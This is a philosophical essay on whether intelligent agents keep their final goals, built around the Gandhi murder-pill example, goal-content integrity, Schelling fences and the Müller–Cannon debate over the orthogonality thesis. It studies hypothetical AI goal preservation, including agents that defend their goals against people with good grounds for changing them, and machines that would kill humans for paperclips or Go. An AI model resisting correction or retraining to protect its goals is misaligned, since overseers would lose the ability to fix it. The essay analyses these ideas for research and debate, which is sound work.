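Even if a superintelligence could want only paperclips, it might not keep that goal. Armstrong's restricted thesis leaves open what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent, and many people expect a machine that can rewrite its own code to give itself a better goal eventually. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often respond with the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would be content with the killing after taking it, but that doesn't persuade him to take it, because he judges the future by the values he has now.

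### Where the pill comes from

Yudkowsky probably invented the pill example, and his first version was about himself rather than Gandhi. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. His draft is dated 31 August 2006. He was answering people who think a friendly AI is impossible because a powerful one could edit its own code to remove any constraint. He agrees that it could, but sees no reason to assume that it would want to. "I would not knowingly swallow a pill that made me enjoy committing murder," he writes, because at present he prefers that other people not die.

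*Re: FAI and SSSM*, a December 2002 message to the SL4 mailing list, contains the same reasoning and predates the pill example. It quotes some lines that appear to be Yudkowsky's about an AI that learns by reward and punishment and can modify itself. The AI would judge possible modifications by its current goals. By that standard its reward system is purely harmful, because the system's only effect is to make those goals less likely to be achieved. The AI would therefore delete the system almost at once.

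By 2010, Gandhi had replaced Yudkowsky in the example. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tell the story in two sentences and infer that "most utility functions should be stable under reflection", provided that the AI can correctly predict the results of changing itself. They also argue that designers should look for an AI that prefers to be friendly, since it would try to stay that way, rather than add a "conscience module" to restrain an AI that wants something terrible.

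The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a close parallel in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters the agent's utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books the original wanted to protect, which is so bad by the original's standards that the original agent would go to great lengths to prevent the alteration. Gandhi only has to decline an offer, but Omohundro's agent has a reason to defend itself against other people, including those with good grounds for wanting to change it.

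### Keeping a goal as a means

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to prevent changes to its own final goals. The argument for expecting it starts with an agent that wants a particular future outcome, such as fewer deaths or more paperclips. Whether that happens depends partly on the agent's later actions, which depend on the goals it has then. If its goals change, its later actions will probably serve the new ones, making the outcome it wants now less likely. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent the change. That reason comes entirely from its present goal, so the agent needs no instinct for self-protection or special attachment to its own character.

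Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final goals. An intelligent agent changes its instrumental goals all the time as it learns what works. Gandhi, for example, might give up a march for a fast. Bostrom thinks keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, as long as another copy with the same goal carries on. The claim may seem odd to people because survival is usually one of their final goals.

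The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the same reasoning in a paperclip maximiser. Something prompts the machine to wonder whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and in most situations the answer is the one it already has. (Whether a truly intelligent agent might find some other criterion is a separate dispute.)

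A numerical example shows how much depends on the standard an agent uses. Suppose the murder pill would lead Gandhi to commit 50 murders. His present utility function subtracts one point for each murder, while the one he would have after the pill adds one. Suppose someone also offers him a "sunrise pill", which would make him want only that the sun rise and give him one point for each sunrise. He has 10,000 days left to live, and because he would no longer care about other people, he would fail to prevent three murders that he would otherwise have stopped.

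| Choice | Murders | Score by his present values | Score by the values he would then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both pills | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the murder pill | 50 | −50 | +50 |
| Take the sunrise pill | 3 | −3 | +10,000 |

An agent with a fixed standard scores every future state by the utility function it has at the moment of choosing. If $u_0$ is that function and $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, the value of an action $a$ is

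$$V_{\text{fixed}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_0(s_t)\,\Big|\,a\Big]$$

In words, the agent imagines taking the action, adds up how good each later state would be by its present values, and averages over the ways things might turn out. An agent with a moving standard scores each state by whatever utility function $u_t$ it will have when that state arrives:

$$V_{\text{moving}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t(s_t)\,\Big|\,a\Big]$$

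The formulas differ only in the subscript of $u$, but the agents behave very differently. With a fixed standard, Gandhi refuses both pills. With a moving standard, he would prefer the murder pill to taking no pill, and would much prefer the sunrise pill to either. An agent with a moving standard welcomes any goal that is easy to satisfy. Such a paperclip maximiser might rewrite itself to want something it already had, and then make no more paperclips. It wouldn't keep its goal, but it wouldn't become kind either, so agents like this give little support to the view that intelligent machines will converge on good values.

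Both versions of Gandhi forecast the same outcomes, including 50 murders. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore doesn't determine which standard an agent uses. But if an agent has a fixed standard, extra intelligence helps it recognise the pills that threaten its goal. This strengthens the case for the orthogonality thesis, because one might have expected greater intelligence to make an agent more likely to give up an odd goal.

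A fixed standard can also explain some choices that seem to show a moving one. For example, a woman who dislikes olives might happily take a pill that made her love them. If she wants to enjoy her meals, the pill would help her enjoy more of them. It would change her tastes but not that goal.

### When an agent would change its goal

Even with a fixed standard, an agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by giving that goal up. In the LessWrong discussion *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), a commenter imagines Alex, who has a talent for painting but only wants more good music, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but only wants more good paintings. They would want to swap goals, because Alex would then paint and Beth would compose, and there would be more good music and more good paintings.

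Gallow gives an even simpler case in *Instrumental Divergence*, a study of the means we should expect a rational agent to choose when we know nothing about its ends. An agent, Sia, has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left. She can keep her present desire only by never pressing the left button, so changing that desire is the best way to satisfy it.

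Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is social signalling. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it will keep its word. The agent could then adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them check. Another is when others have preferences about what the agent wants, and it may gain by satisfying or frustrating those preferences. For example, a stamp collector might offer a paperclip maximiser a warehouse of paperclips on condition that it came to love stamps.

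An agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as wanting to become someone motivated by compassion. Finally, goals take up memory and processing time. If part of a utility function covers a situation that will almost certainly never arise, the agent may save resources by deleting that part. A paperclip maximiser with ten thousand pages of instructions about paperclips on Neptune might delete them if it never expected to get there.

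In Häggström's more dramatic example, an AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a weaker paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt its captor's goal. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The captive works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

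Häggström notes that the ultimatum works on agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two classical accounts of rational choice, but apparently not on agents that follow functional decision theory. Roughly, an agent of the functional kind chooses as if it were setting a policy that others can predict, and nobody gains by threatening an agent whose policy is never to give in. Which theory is correct remains controversial, so it is unclear whether an ideally rational paperclip maximiser would give in.

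In all these cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal, as the fixed-standard formula predicts. But the cases weaken the conclusion, since we can say only that a capable agent will keep its final goals unless giving them up serves them better. Häggström expects such changes to happen rarely or never outside special situations in which agents bargain with or threaten each other. That seems right for an AI with no serious rivals. In a world full of AIs that could read each other's code, those situations might be common, and AIs might change their goals quite often.

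Human behavior is harder to explain this way. Bostrom mentions a person who decides to have a child and predicts that she will come to value it for its own sake, although she does not particularly value it now and may not even like children. Unlike Gandhi, who refuses the pill, she seems happy to change her final goals. Bostrom suggests that she may already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in that way. Or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which require the change in her goals. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are.

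These explanations may be true of many parents, but almost any change of heart can be redescribed as the result of a deeper goal that stayed the same. If defenders of goal preservation always explain changes this way, no human life could be evidence against the claim that people preserve their final goals, and we wouldn't learn much from that claim about how people behave.

### Many small pills

Gandhi knows exactly what the original pill does, and it does all its damage at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) replaces it with a series of weaker pills. Each reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by 1% of its original level and comes with $1 million. The first looks like a good bargain, because a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives.

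Suppose that Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant to murder. He takes five pills and intends to stop at 95. But now that his reluctance is 95, he is comfortable with anything down to 90. At 90 he is comfortable with 85, and so on. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder, an outcome that would have appalled him when he took the first pill.

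Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he starts. He could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five then becomes a "Schelling point", an arbitrary point that matters because everyone treats it as the limit.

The danger to Gandhi depends on how well he predicts his own later choices. Gallow describes two views of how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. On the "resolute" view, the agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it even when its later preferences favour something else. A resolute Gandhi takes five pills and stops. On the more orthodox "sophisticated" view, the agent works backwards from the end, predicts what its later self will do at each stage, and treats those choices as given.

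A sophisticated Gandhi doesn't end up at 0 either. If his reluctance had fallen to 5, he would take all the remaining pills, since 0 is only five points lower. At 6 he would refuse, because he could see that one more pill would lead him to 5 and then to 0, one point more than he accepts losing. By the same reasoning, he would refuse at 12, 18 and every other multiple of six up to 96. The original Gandhi can therefore take four pills, collect $4 million and trust himself to refuse the fifth without an oath.

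That calculation depends on perfect knowledge of the pills and of every later version of Gandhi. If he is slightly wrong about how tolerant he will be at 96, he may continue to 90 or far lower. People can rarely measure changes in their values so precisely. The small pills therefore show that an agent can apply a fixed standard at every step and still end up in a state it would have hated at the start, if it fails to foresee how each change will affect later decisions. This is why it matters so much that Yudkowsky and colleagues limit the original example to an AI that correctly predicts the results of changing itself. They point out that an AI improving itself may have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

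### The timing problem

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenged a different step, from having a goal to having a reason to keep it. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality, which requires only that agents take the means to their ends. Before Gandhi takes the pill he has killed nobody, so he hasn't failed. Afterwards he kills people, but he no longer has the goal of sparing them, so that goal can't require anything of him. He never fails to achieve a goal while he has it, which they call the timing problem. They claim only that abandoning a goal wouldn't be irrational in this narrow sense, not that intelligent agents will do it.

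Critics place the mistake at the moment of decision. One of them simplifies an example from the paper about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, leaving the wall alone on the second day isn't irrational, because she no longer cares about it. But when she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. She passed up a necessary means to an end she had at the time, which is a textbook case of instrumental irrationality.

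Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure that it will later lack something it needs for its goal. They make an exception when the thing it needs is the goal itself, because losing the goal never makes an agent fail at a goal it has at the time. The critic replies that someone is instrumentally irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she still has that goal when it goes unachieved.

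The critic's argument seems stronger. Consider a woman who wants her savings to go to her children when she dies, and knows that they won't unless she signs a will. If she doesn't bother to sign one, she will never fail at a goal she still has, because when the savings go elsewhere she will be dead and have no goals. Yet she looks irrational now. Southan, Ward and Semler could say that signing a will is an ordinary means and so falls outside their exception, but their reason for the exception would apply equally to her failure to sign.

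Another reply is that when people say Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, part of what they mean is that he doesn't want his future self to kill, even if that self wants to. He would protect that value for the same reason that he would protect a stranger. A pure egoist cares about his own pleasure in much the same way, and would avoid a treatment that made him generous. On this view, the AIs to worry about are those that care about something as Gandhi does, which includes holding to a fixed standard.

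Southan answers that this makes the notion of a final goal too narrow. An agent could want something for its own sake in a shallower way than Gandhi does. An AI might aim to destroy buildings without caring what its future aims are. We can picture such an agent counting murders, or surviving buildings, only while it still has the relevant goal. It would score taking the murder pill at 0, because it would have stopped counting by the time of the 50 murders. It would also score refusing at 0, so it would have no preference, and a small bribe would decide the matter. This is roughly the attitude Southan, Ward and Semler think an agent could have without being irrational, though they don't propose it as a formula.

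Nobody would describe a man with that attitude as committed to nonviolence, so the reply is right about Gandhi, but Southan is right that a machine needn't resemble him. Southan also grants that an agent might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, and he finds it plausible that AIs that care about things as people do would protect what they care about. He objects that Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about nearly any superintelligence, however alien, and this argument covers only those that care in that way.

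The example is still valid after this dispute, but it supports a different conclusion. Gandhi refuses because he has a fixed standard, which his intelligence doesn't give him. Someone who expects a future AI to behave like Gandhi needs a reason to think that its builders or its training process will produce an agent with such a standard. One critic offers as a reason that nobody has yet found a satisfactory mathematical description of an agent that is useful and also indifferent to changes in its goals. An agent with a moving standard doesn't fit that description, for example, because it would swap its goal for an easier one at the first opportunity.

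### Would most goals protect themselves?

The ultimatum and the two buttons show that goal preservation has exceptions, but not how common they are. To estimate this, Gallow imagines that Sia's desires are chosen at random. Every possible outcome is equally likely to suit her, her desires are as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others. Gallow then asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

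When Sia faces a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, however the acts are described. She tends to keep her desires only when she faces a series of choices, since only then can her present desires influence what she does later.

For example, if Sia keeps her desires, she will later choose between outcomes A and B. If she lets them change, she will choose between C and D, and she knows that her new desires will lead her to choose C. Because chance picked her present desires, A, B and C are equally likely to be her favourite of the three. She does better by keeping her desires if her favourite is A or B, since she will later choose it, and by letting them change if it is C. She therefore has a two-in-three chance of preferring to keep them.

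Gallow concludes that rational agents with random desires are biased towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as survival, although these agents do tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance and acts that give them more choices later. So goal preservation is one of the better-supported parts of instrumental convergence.

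Gallow claims only a bias towards protecting one's goals, with odds better than even. This is much weaker than saying that any capable agent will defend its goals no matter what. Gallow also warns against assuming that an agent will pursue something just because it would help her. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Guarding one's goals has drawbacks too, and sometimes they will outweigh the benefit. The result also describes the mathematics of choice when we know nothing about an agent, but the people who build AIs don't pick goals at random and usually know something about the agent.

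### From Gandhi to other minds

The Gandhi example can explain how an agent could keep its goal while becoming much more intelligent. Suppose a paperclip maximiser always judges changes to itself by how many paperclips would result, can foresee those results, and has no rival offering it more paperclips in exchange for giving up its goal. It would then have a reason to keep that goal through every improvement it made. Anyone who expects it to stop valuing paperclips has to explain which of these conditions would fail, or why it would come to judge its goal by another standard.

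The example is about an agent keeping a goal it already has, so it can't show that an agent could have the paperclip goal to begin with. Someone who thinks that every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes benevolent can accept the whole story and add that benevolent minds will refuse the murder pill. Gandhi, who was both clever and kind, fits that view well. The example supports a claim about whether goals last, though people who argue about the orthogonality thesis often treat it as evidence that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. That broader claim has to rest on the arguments about planners, payment and oracles.

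The story is also persuasive partly because of the goal its inventors chose. Gandhi has a moral reason to refuse: murder is wrong, and he shouldn't turn himself into a murderer. Readers share that reason, which may be why his refusal seems obviously sensible. Southan points out that an argument about all rational agents can't rely on moral truths, so it has to set the moral reason aside. A paperclip maximiser that refuses a pill that would make it love ecosystems has only the instrumental reason, so the case for its refusal is less obvious.

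erratio tests this with a man called Charlie, who is deeply depressed and certain that life is meaningless. A pill would cure him permanently and without side effects. He refuses it, because he doesn't want his future self to believe that everything is fine when he now "knows" that it isn't. His reasoning looks like Gandhi's, but most people admire Gandhi's refusal and wish that Charlie would take the pill. A commenter suggests that he might be persuaded if he also cared about something else, such as a family who suffer from his depression. That would fit a fixed standard, since he would be weighing one of his present values against another.

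The cases differ somewhat because Charlie is defending a belief as well as a value, and the belief may be false. Evidence could in principle correct him, but no fact about pills would show Gandhi that he is wrong not to want people to die. Still, the comparison shows that an agent's reluctance to change is not evidence that its beliefs or values are worth keeping. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point about whole societies, arguing that an AI that faithfully preserved the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They think most random changes to values would be worse still, so they want an AI that can improve its values without letting them drift, perhaps by doing what people would have told it to do if they had known more and thought faster.

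Real minds may not be as stable as the imaginary Gandhi, and people were arguing about this before the pill example was written. In May 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the SL4 mailing list that our intuitions about the stability of complex systems are very likely to be wrong. He compared arguments about stable goals to the theories of stable weather that were popular until people understood chaos. He expected real study of the subject to begin once researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that a mind trying to improve itself isn't like the weather, because it makes choices. He argued that anyone who sees only random drift in such a mind has missed the forces that make the process more than random.

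Yudkowsky is right that choice makes a difference, and the fixed-standard formula shows how. But an agent can refuse a change to its values only if it notices the change coming. Gandhi knows what the pill would do to him, while most of what alters people's values comes without warning, and they learn its effects years later, if at all. Goertzel's doubt is strongest where an agent can't inspect its own goals or can't predict what a change will do to them. Humans are clearly in that position, and researchers can now test by experiment how far trained AI systems are in it too.

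The historical Gandhi was less fixed than the one in the story, and his nonviolence was never a simple rule against killing. In 1918 he toured villages in Gujarat to recruit Indian soldiers for the British army. He thought cowardice worse than violence, and told people who lacked the courage to resist peacefully that they should hit back. He once had a suffering calf put to death and held its leg during the injection. According to *gandhi wants a gun*, an essay on the episode, he felt that *ahimsa*, his principle of nonviolence, "demanded that the agony should be ended by ending life itself". He thought violence lay in the intention, so a slap given in anger is violent but the same slap given to keep an injured patient awake is not. When a reporter asked him in 1931 what his programme was, he described a free India with no high or low classes, no discrimination against women and no intoxicants.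 It would still have a very small army, as Lummis (2010) recounts in *The Smallest Army Imaginable*.

None of this shows that he would have taken the pill. The calf and the army can both be read as decisions about what nonviolence required in difficult circumstances, so his final goal may not have changed. His views on caste are a better example of real change. In the early 1920s he defended the rule against marriage between castes, but by the mid-1940s he would bless almost no marriages except those between castes. If the rule had been one of his final goals, and he had judged every influence on him by the values he held in 1921, he would have had a reason to avoid whatever changed his mind. But he may have valued something deeper all along, such as truth or equality, and the rule was only his early idea of what it required.

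## Would a truly intelligent agent question its own goal?

Gandhi defended a rule about marriage for years and then gave it up, and most people would say that his judgement had improved. Many critics of the orthogonality thesis expect a superintelligence to revise its goals in the same way. They argue that it would outperform people in virtually all domains of interest, including judging whether a goal is worth having, so it would soon see that paperclips aren't worth a single life. Unlike Loosemore's objection, this one applies even if the machine's makers really wanted paperclips, because it is an objection to the goal itself.

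### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this expectation into a criticism of what they take to be the standard argument that AI is dangerous. The argument has two premises:

1. People could realistically end up with a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

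The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning human-like intelligence but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without considering whether the goal is good. The argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises, as in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark." They add that counting instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold for only that part, and the rest might include the ability to judge goals.

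Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the instrumental meaning of intelligence throughout. But programs already play chess and Go better than any human and threaten nobody, since a chess program deals only with the board. A dangerous program would have to take into account things like its electricity supply or its opponent's fears. They call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its frame. A foot soldier works within one frame, looking for good ways to follow orders and stay alive. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that to threaten humanity, a machine would need something like the general's ability. But if it can widen its frame that far, they see no reason why it would stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

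The general is an odd example, because she gives up the battle to win the war and never questions the war. Another example in the paper is an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter imagines a parent who thinks just as far beyond the game but decides that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and so plays to win. The two adults act differently because they want different things for the child. A machine could likewise be very good at thinking beyond its immediate task without ever doubting the goal that the task serves.

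### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI readily assume that it could have four of them:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
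- So would killing all humans, so it should do that.

The other ten are thoughts that, according to Müller and Cannon, the machine somehow cannot have. They include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may cause suffering, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon doubt that any kind of intelligence could be broad enough to have the first group of thoughts but too narrow to have these ten.

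Häggström replies that they confuse being able to consider whether a thought is true with being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen thoughts, since people can. But greater intelligence can make an agent less likely to accept a thought. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

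He applies this to another thought on the list, that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. If "utility" means the machine's own utility, it is the number of Go games the machine wins. Keeping everything else equal then means keeping the number of wins equal, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero. The thought is therefore false, and the machine is intelligent enough to reject it.

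This reading works for "utility", which has a technical sense, but it is a strange way to read the moral words on the list. Someone who says that promise-breaking is wrong doesn't usually mean that it gets in the way of her own goals. In the LessWrong discussion, Müller and Cannon explain that even by "utility" they meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Häggström's reply still holds, because he also considers the possibility that the machine's thought is about suffering or the Ten Commandments. The machine could agree that killing everyone would cause a great deal of suffering or break a commandment, and carry on because its only goal is to win at Go. As one commenter puts it, under the orthogonality thesis agents can consider any proposition, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them." Häggström grants that the case would be different if there were moral truths that moved anyone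 who understood them.

Another commenter offers a way to imagine being such a machine. Suppose you know for certain that everyone around you is an unconscious figure in a simulation, and that the real human race, including your children, is locked in secret prisons and will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the figure playing black without hesitation. You would understand the idea that an honest win is more honourable, but it wouldn't sway you. The idea that some things matter more than this game would seem crazy.

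The story makes it easier to see how a clear-headed agent could think all fourteen thoughts and still put Go first. But the person in it is devoted to Go only as a means of saving her children, so the story, like the payment argument, leaves open whether a game could be anyone's final goal.

### Four ways to keep a strange goal

According to Müller and Cannon, anyone who thinks that a generally intelligent machine could keep pursuing paperclips has to explain why reflection would not stop it. They suggest that the machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the revision. They say that all four possibilities conflict with the fact that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, change them, and act accordingly.

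Häggström rejects two of these himself. A machine that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence. A machine also can't revise its goal without acting on the revision, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts to achieve.

He is less sure whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would constantly review its instrumental goals, since choosing good means is a large part of intelligence. People find it useful to reflect on their lives as a whole, and they seem to do this more than other animals. "Extrapolating wildly", he writes, one might expect a superintelligence to do it even more. But he thinks the question is open and may depend on how people design the machine.

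His main answer is that the machine would reflect on its goal but almost never change it, because it would judge any new goal by its current one, as Gandhi does when offered the pill.

Müller and Cannon's appeal to human experience doesn't refute this. If the thesis is that a certain kind of agent could exist, it can be true even if people are not always like that. People also reflect for decades without changing their deepest commitments. One commenter imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become steadily more intelligent and never switch countries, because their loyalties came from history and had little to do with logic. The claim that both would have to give up nationalism at some level of intelligence needs an argument.

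Defenders of the thesis often go further and deny that people change their final goals. For example, a woman wants chocolate, reads how much fat is in it, and changes her mind because she would rather be thin. On their view, she only wanted chocolate as a means to something else. Häggström thinks people try out different aims in life partly because they don't clearly know what they want. A paperclip maximiser would know what it wants, and he compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

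In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This fits the claim that final goals don't change, but it implausibly excludes a mother's desire for her daughter's happiness, which she wants for its own sake. Dung more plausibly suggests that, because people and AI systems are very different, goals might be independent of reasoning in machines even if they aren't in people.

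Even if reflection would eventually destroy the paperclip goal, it might come too late to help anyone. A commenter imagines a machine that is too busy with Go to think about ethics. It wipes out all life, covers the galaxies with computers and proves every theorem about the game. Thirty million years later, it reflects and realises that Go didn't matter. Another commenter points out that a machine might reflect the way a lawyer prepares a case, using its skill to find the best arguments for what it already wants, as many clever people do.

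### Understanding without caring

Dung thinks the objection misreads the thesis, which says that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might understand better than anyone what it ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, this understanding gives it no motive to behave well or to change its goal, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips.

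This also greatly weakens the charge of equivocation. Armstrong, who would have preferred the word "efficiency", could use it in both premises. A machine that was extremely efficient in every kind of situation would be hard to control, and it could have almost any goal. If its goal were to make paperclips, it could write a brilliant essay on ethics whenever that would lead to more of them. Häggström similarly says he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

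Müller and Cannon anticipated the reply that a machine might know what is right and not care. They rightly say it needs a defence, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can really know that an act is right without being moved to do it. But they also say that anyone who makes this reply no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That seems mistaken, because the thesis says that a machine could understand morality perfectly and still want only paperclips.

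A more serious worry is that Dung and Häggström assume what they are trying to prove. Dung's defence depends on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the machine already has. This is very close to what the critics deny, since they think an agent could drop a goal just because it sees that the goal is worthless.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of what he was defending.

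The claim that only existing goals can motivate an agent is trivially true if whatever motivates an agent counts by definition as one of its existing goals. The claim then gives us no reason to be reassured or alarmed, because it is consistent with both a machine that stops making paperclips tomorrow and one that never stops. If the claim is instead about how minds work, it needs evidence, and people who seem to change their deepest aims are some evidence against it.

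Defenders of the thesis need only one possible machine whose moral conclusions don't affect its final goals. The island planner could be such a machine if we gave it a second program that writes superb essays about whether stripping the island would be wrong, and left its utility function unchanged. The planner would read the essays and use them to predict what moral philosophers would do, but it would still score its plans by the number of paperclips. This argument assumes that a mind built this way could be highly intelligent, which critics can still dispute.

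The LessWrong discussion reached the same point. One commenter offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, as a clear example of a superintelligence whose goal doesn't change. Another replied that AIXI doesn't show that an agent can reason about its goals and keep them, because it can't reason about its goals at all. AIXI could predict every word that a committee of philosophers would say about its reward signal, and the two sides disagree, roughly, about whether that counts as reasoning about its goal. To win the argument, a critic would have to show that a mind can't become very capable without the kind of reasoning that AIXI lacks. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued for such a link, based on how people learn, but Müller and Cannon don't try to establish one. When a commenter pressed them on how goals relate to each other, they agreed that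 they had no theory of goals.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis can also beg the question. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that any AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. But a machine could know all this about goals without being moved by it. To act on this knowledge, the machine would have to care whether its own goal was valid, and Totschnig assumes that it would.

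Even if Totschnig is right, the machine might not end up with good values. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but that we can't hope to keep a superintelligence under our control. On Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that a machine with general intelligence would be free to reject any values people gave it, including good ones.

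Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the agent reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if reflection always leads to the one true morality. There may also be a moderate number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have less freedom than the thesis suggests, and would need to give the machine an initial goal from which reflection leads to a good resting place.

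### Petersen's argument from unfinished goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that an agent can start reflecting on its goal without having to care about anything new. Most goals are too vague to act on as they stand, he says, so an agent has to work out what its own goal is. Bostrom agrees that nobody could write a complex human goal in code and that a machine would have to learn it. Petersen thinks that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this reasoning can bring in ethical considerations.

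He thinks even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap when used. It also doesn't settle whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into more paperclips.

That last question could make a big difference to the island planner. Suppose it isn't sure whether to count everything shaped like a paperclip or only those that someone could use. One proposal for machines that learn their goals, which Bostrom discusses, is to weigh each possible utility function by the probability that it is the right one. If $p$ is the probability that shape is enough, the value of a plan $a$ is

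$$V(a)=p\,u_{\text{shape}}(a)+(1-p)\,u_{\text{use}}(a)$$

The planner might put this probability at 20%.

| Plan | If shape is enough | If someone must be able to use them | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Melt down the cars and boats as well | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Strip the whole island | 2,000,000 | 0 | 400,000 |

The planner now melts down the cars and boats but doesn't strip the island. It would have stripped the island if it had put the probability above 25%. So the vagueness of the goal can save lives, as Petersen suggests. But the plan it chooses still kills 100 people, because it needs only some of the people to use the paperclips.

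The planner also has to get its probabilities from somewhere, which leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, in which it seems impossible to learn a final goal. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper standard that was its final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

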